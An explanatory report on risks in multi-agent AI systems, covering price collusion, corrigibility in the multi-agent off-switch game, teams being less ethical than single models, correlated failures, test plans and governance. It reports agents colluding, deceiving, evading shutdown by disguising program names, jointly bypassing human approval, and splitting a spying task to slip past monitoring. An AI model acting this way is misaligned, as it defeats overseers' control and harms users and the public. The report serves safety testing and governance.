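European Union law makes a similar but slightly different distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but it lets firms adapt independently to what their competitors do. In its 2016 *Eturas* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered travel agencies whose shared booking system had sent a message announcing a cap on discounts. It held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message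 had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. The case still depended on a message and the agencies' knowledge of it, and there may be neither when AI agents only watch prices.

### Who is liable?

Glad argues that people remain responsible for decisions they hand to a machine, and that "the model did it" is no defence. In his view, intent depends on what people knew when they contributed to a system and relied on it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control.

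These principles apply fairly well to the agents in Anthropic's game that agreed on price floors. Their messages would be evidence of an agreement, and a firm that read them and carried on would struggle to claim ignorance. A firm that never read them is a harder case. Glad warned companies to understand how their pricing technology works, but he described his remarks as questions, not as a new theory for bringing charges.

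The argument for still holding the seller responsible is that the seller chooses the model and the prompt and keeps the extra profit. But Fish and colleagues point out that a seller might ask the model whether it would collude and get a reassuring answer, as they did from GPT-4. The outcome also depends on the competitor's agent, which the seller can't test in advance. Holding the developer responsible has a similar weakness, because the same model may compete or keep prices high depending on how customers deploy it.

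A regulator could charge sellers for the harm they cause, whether or not anyone intended it, as Garra's damages remedy does. The law would have to change first, because American and European rules on collusion penalise coordination between firms, not high prices themselves. The regulator would also have to estimate the competitive price in every market it supervised.

The operator of an online marketplace could impose such charges through its terms of access, but may have no reason to. In the two-firm market at the start of this section, total sales are worth about 139 at the competitive price and 140 at the monopoly price. An operator that takes a percentage of sales would therefore earn slightly more if the firms colluded.

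## Testing whether control holds when conditions change

Testing agents for selfishness and collusion shows an operator how they behave with the partners, group sizes and payoffs used in the tests. All of these can change after release, and so can the models themselves. Agents may also find ways around the measures that restrain them.

### Why a passed test may stop applying

New partners can expose a weakness that familiar partners never exploited. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a Claude agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have caught the lies by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A test with four honest scouts would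 not have shown how easily the Sonnet models could be misled.

Adding agents can have a similar effect. When Anthropic enlarged its teams of game-building agents from 10 to 80, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this drop mostly by keeping to their own files, so their better results don't show that they could work together on shared files.

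A rule that works can fail when the payoffs change. In the four-player public goods game, a fine of 0.6 is enough to make selfish agents contribute because keeping a unit gains an agent only 0.5. If the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.4, a contributor gets back 0.35 of its unit, so keeping the unit gains 0.65, which is more than the fine. Selfish agents then stop contributing, even though everyone would still be better off if all contributed (1.4 each instead of 1).

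A model update can bring back old behaviour. In Andon Labs' business simulation, Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had dropped.

Agents can also adapt to the control. In the code-migration conflict, agents shut down one another's programs by searching for their names. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its program a harmless-looking name with a random part that changed each time. Agents could try the same trick on an operator that blocked unwanted programs by name. Training can also make agents adapt to a control, but more slowly. Anderson warns that if a bad behaviour earns high rewards and developers add a language model to catch it, training will push the agents to hide the behaviour better.

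### Agents that wait for approval alone but not together

When other controls fail, the operator's last resort is to stop the agents and let a person decide. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can still bypass human oversight together.

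They start with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how much its action is worth to the person. It treats the value as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows the true value but sometimes chooses badly, and a higher β means more bad choices. With β at 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. Waiting is at least as good for the agent as acting or switching off when

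−σ² ÷ 2β ≤ μ ≤ σ² ÷ 2β.

When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it is confident enough to act without asking.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If the other agent switched off, each would wait for the marketing manager, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what the first and second agents expect the firm to gain:

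| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents expect a good result if they both wait. But the first agent expects 0.02 more from launching immediately, because the manager can then no longer choose to run only the second campaign. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The only stable outcome is for both to launch, although both expect this to be worse than waiting together.

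Neither agent is selfish, because both receive whatever the firm receives. They disagree only about which campaign is good, so making them more generous would not bring the manager back into the decision.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility carries over to a group of any size if the value of the agents' joint actions is exactly the sum of their separate values. Even a small departure from this can change an agent's decision. Suppose there is a fixed bonus of 0.15 when two agents both act. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if the other agent acts, the first agent's action contributes 0.55, so it acts too.

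Both examples use agents that are close to the limit. An agent that expected its action to be worth 0.1 would keep waiting with any bonus up to 0.4. The advice is to keep the effects of agents' decisions separate where possible, and to be especially careful with agents that are nearly confident enough to act alone.

Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler example in an earlier version of the paper, in which two countries each have an agent that responds to cyberattacks. Each agent gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. An agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so an agent that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Waiting together is stable in this case, but only while each agent trusts the other to wait.

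These results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test them on language models. The agents in their model choose at the same time, cannot communicate and have a single overseer. Communication might help two agents agree to wait, or it might let one mislead the other. An operator can compare how often an agent waits for approval when it works alone with how often it waits when it knows that another agent might act first.

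### Teams that behave worse than one model

Language models can also behave worse in a team than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single Claude models and to teams of copies of the same model. In ten tasks, drawn from cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, the agents wrote business proposals. In one of these, they proposed ways for a regional bank to grow. Countrywide Financial had addressed the same problem through discriminatory lending and paid a $355 million settlement. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

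The business and ethical goals conflicted in each task. False news articles attracted more views, for example, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored each proposal's ethics by how well the proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

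Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. Managers split the work into narrow parts, such as financial projections, and the agents assigned to them didn't consider the ethics of the whole. Agents that objected often lost influence, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news task, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had built a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal anyway.

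Changing how the team was organised made little difference across 90 variations with 3 to 16 agents, but upgrading the model had more effect. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the business proposals (from 0.48 to 0.05) and the sepsis task (from 0.15 to 0.01), but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. An operator that tested only the first two tasks would have concluded that the upgrade had solved the problem.

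The gap also did not appear clearly in every model. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 Mini's teams struggled to send emails in the right format. The study shows that a team can be less ethical than its members, but not how often this happens in general. The agents shared a goal, so the lapses came from how the team divided its work and handled objections rather than from competition between agents.

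Attackers have already exploited this weakness outside experiments. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking parts and gave these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the parts formed a spying campaign.

Groups of agents can also fail at decisions that a single agent would get right with the same facts. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, a majority of the four chose correctly in about 85% of trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17–36% with the other models. Testing each agent's judgement alone would not have revealed this, because the failures came from what the agents shared and whom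 they believed.

### When every agent makes the same mistake

Copies of a model often make the same choice when they face the same situation. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

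A duplicate name is only a nuisance, but in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the same uniformity led all the agents to defect at once.

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail. But identical agents facing the same situation will either all fail or all avoid failure.

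| | 100 independent agents | 100 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 10 fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

An operator cannot tell which kind of group it has from the average failure rate, which is the same for both. A company that could cope with one failure a day but not with 100 would be fine with the independent agents, but with the identical ones it could expect 100 failures in a single day about once every 100 days.

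Identical agents are also harder to test. One trial has a 63% chance of revealing a failure with 100 independent agents, but only a 1% chance with 100 identical ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing the shared failure, the operator would need to test 299 different situations. Adding more copies to the same situation would not help.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Using models from several companies should help, though probably less than hoped. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

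Reid and colleagues also describe a case where different models reinforced one another's mistake. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping organise an event. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real.

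Anderson sees similar copying in the July attack on Hugging Face, where one agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds to continue. He cautions that the agents probably found the shared message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers changed them. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so the monitor is less likely to fail along with them.

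### A test plan in six steps

An operator can test for these failures by starting with the tests that need the fewest resources and involving real users last. It should set the limits for each step before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit them.

| Step | What changes | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfamiliar partners | Whom the agents meet | Partners can keep exploiting the agents, or the agents harm outsiders |
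| 2. More selfish agents | Their share of the group, from none to all | Welfare collapses at a share that could occur in use |
| 3. Larger groups | The number of agents, to beyond the planned maximum | Welfare collapses at or below the planned maximum |
| 4. Removing the mechanism | Whether fines, records or mediators are working | Serious harm occurs before the operator could restore them |
| 5. Long runs | The length of the run | Cooperation is still declining at the end |
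| 6. Staged release | The number of real users | Any measure crosses its stop limit |

The first step follows Melting Pot, the suite of simulated worlds that includes Clean Up and Commons Harvest. According to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), agents first train in a simulated world. Some of them then enter test scenarios in the same world, alongside teammates that follow policies learned beforehand. Because the world stays the same, a drop in performance points to the change of partners as the cause.

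*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends this kind of evaluation to language models in situations where interests partly conflict. An operator should test its agent with a range of partners, including copies of the agent, other companies' models, a constant defector, an extortioner and a liar. It should keep some of these partners hidden from the people who tune the agent until the test.

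In the second step, the operator replaces cooperative agents with selfish ones a few at a time and looks for a sudden drop in welfare. The operator should then put the cooperative agents back. If welfare doesn't recover, a brief influx of selfish agents could cause lasting damage, as it would among players using grim trigger.

The third step matters because success in small groups can be misleading, as it was for Gemini's common-pool strategies. The operator should also combine the worst conditions from the first three steps. A system might cope with 30% selfish agents or with twice as many agents in total, but not with both at once.

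Removing the mechanism shows whether it was responsible for the cooperation. If cooperation collapses, the operator learns how much time it would have to repair a broken payment system or monitor. The operator should run some of these trials without telling the agents, since they may behave differently if they know nobody is checking.

Long runs reveal failures that are rare or develop slowly. If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each round, it has about a 10% chance of appearing within 100 rounds and about a 95% chance within 3,000. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that models become worse at keeping information private as a conversation grows, so tests with a single exchange underestimate the risk of leaks.

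In a staged release, the operator starts with a few agents and limits how much each can spend, how many requests it can send and whom it can contact. With ten identical agents instead of 100, a shared failure is no less likely, but it affects only ten agents. The operator should add agents only after the first ones have run long enough that the problems it is worried about would have appeared.

The stop rule should state what the operator measures, what value triggers a stop and who may restart the system. For fast agents, the stop must be automatic. An agent that sends 30 requests a second, like those that flooded Anthropic's job queue, would send 18,000 in the ten minutes it might take a person to respond. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that an operator can restore agents to their last good state. They also note that withdrawing an agent's permissions must interrupt tasks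 already under way. Neither measure can recall an email or recover money that an agent has already sent.

At any step, the operator should halt the release if an agent disables a human stop, evades it or acts early to avoid it. One case is enough because a single failure in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.6%, and copies of the agent may all fail together. The operator should find the cause and repeat the whole step before continuing. After a model update, the operator should go back to the first step.

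### When agents cross organisational boundaries

A stop rule works only if someone has the authority to use it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the framework by Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, on 10 August 2026. The framework sorts systems by how much governance the interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can act |
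|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A company's internal agents | All the agents come from one organisation | That organisation |
| Federated | A marketplace with agreed rules | The shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open | Agents meeting on the public internet | Verification, or none | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action for the rest |

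Reid and colleagues ask organisations to work out which tier they are in, choose controls to match, and recognise which risks they cannot control alone. Organisations can easily choose the wrong tier. A company that thinks it controls its entire customer-service system may be wrong, because a customer can send an AI agent to make an enquiry, and the company does not govern that agent.

In a federated system, each organisation governs its own agents and follows the common agreement. In an open environment, an organisation should distrust unknown agents by default, verify what it can and limit the damage that each interaction could do.

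Every agent should also have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, because the usual deterrents, such as dismissal, don't work on an agent that can disappear and return under another identity. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a lasting identity linked to a named owner, and logging what it did and which messages it passed on. An agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and the receiving agent should check its authority again before each sensitive action. The framework makes these recommendations for a single organisation and extends them to the other tiers.

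Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls but don't prescribe any, and they make no policy recommendations. The publication also states that it doesn't commit the government to a particular course of action.

Naming an owner for every agent does not settle who is responsible for a collective failure. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that harm can arise from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case no single agent caused it. An investigator would know which owners to contact, but not who should pay. Organisations that share a system could agree in advance who may suspend it and how they would divide losses.

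The party that can act may also have no reason to. A marketplace, for example, may earn slightly more when its sellers collude. In the open tier, a party may have a good reason to act but lack the power, as SourceHut had no power over the crawlers' owners. The framework is most useful for showing where these gaps are, and a regulator or standards body would have to fill them.

### Simulations and real deployments

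One could object that most of the evidence for these dangers comes from simulations that are very unlike real systems. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected their agents. When companies did link agents in sequence, often only one was active at a time, and it passed all its information to the next. A simulation of 512 users whose assistants compete for resources is weak evidence about such a system.

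Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for caution in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They argue that a real society of agents would need members with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to make decisions, and a large population with lasting interactions. None of the systems they reviewed has all four. Social simulations can be large, but their agents have few separate interests. Agents in economic simulations do have separate interests, but these simulations are usually small and tightly constrained.

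The objection is strongest against precise forecasts. A collapse at 40% cooperative agents in a simulated game gives no reason to expect the same threshold in a marketplace. But similar failures have happened outside simulations, including the overloaded websites, the attack on Hugging Face and AI Village's search for the missing list. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, stored files and control of a computer. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that used resources without limit.

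These cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. The researchers in Shapira's study were looking for failures. According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack and was using models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. A released product with its normal safeguards might have behaved better.

Simulations are more useful for blocking a release than for approving one. If the system fails in a realistic simulation, the operator has a specific problem to fix, but passing is evidence only about the conditions the operator thought to include. Measuring how often failures occur with real users requires a staged release.

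Tests also need limits. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, as did Mythos 5's attempt to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. An operator that gives agents internet access during a test should apply the same spending limits, monitoring and stop rule as in a release.
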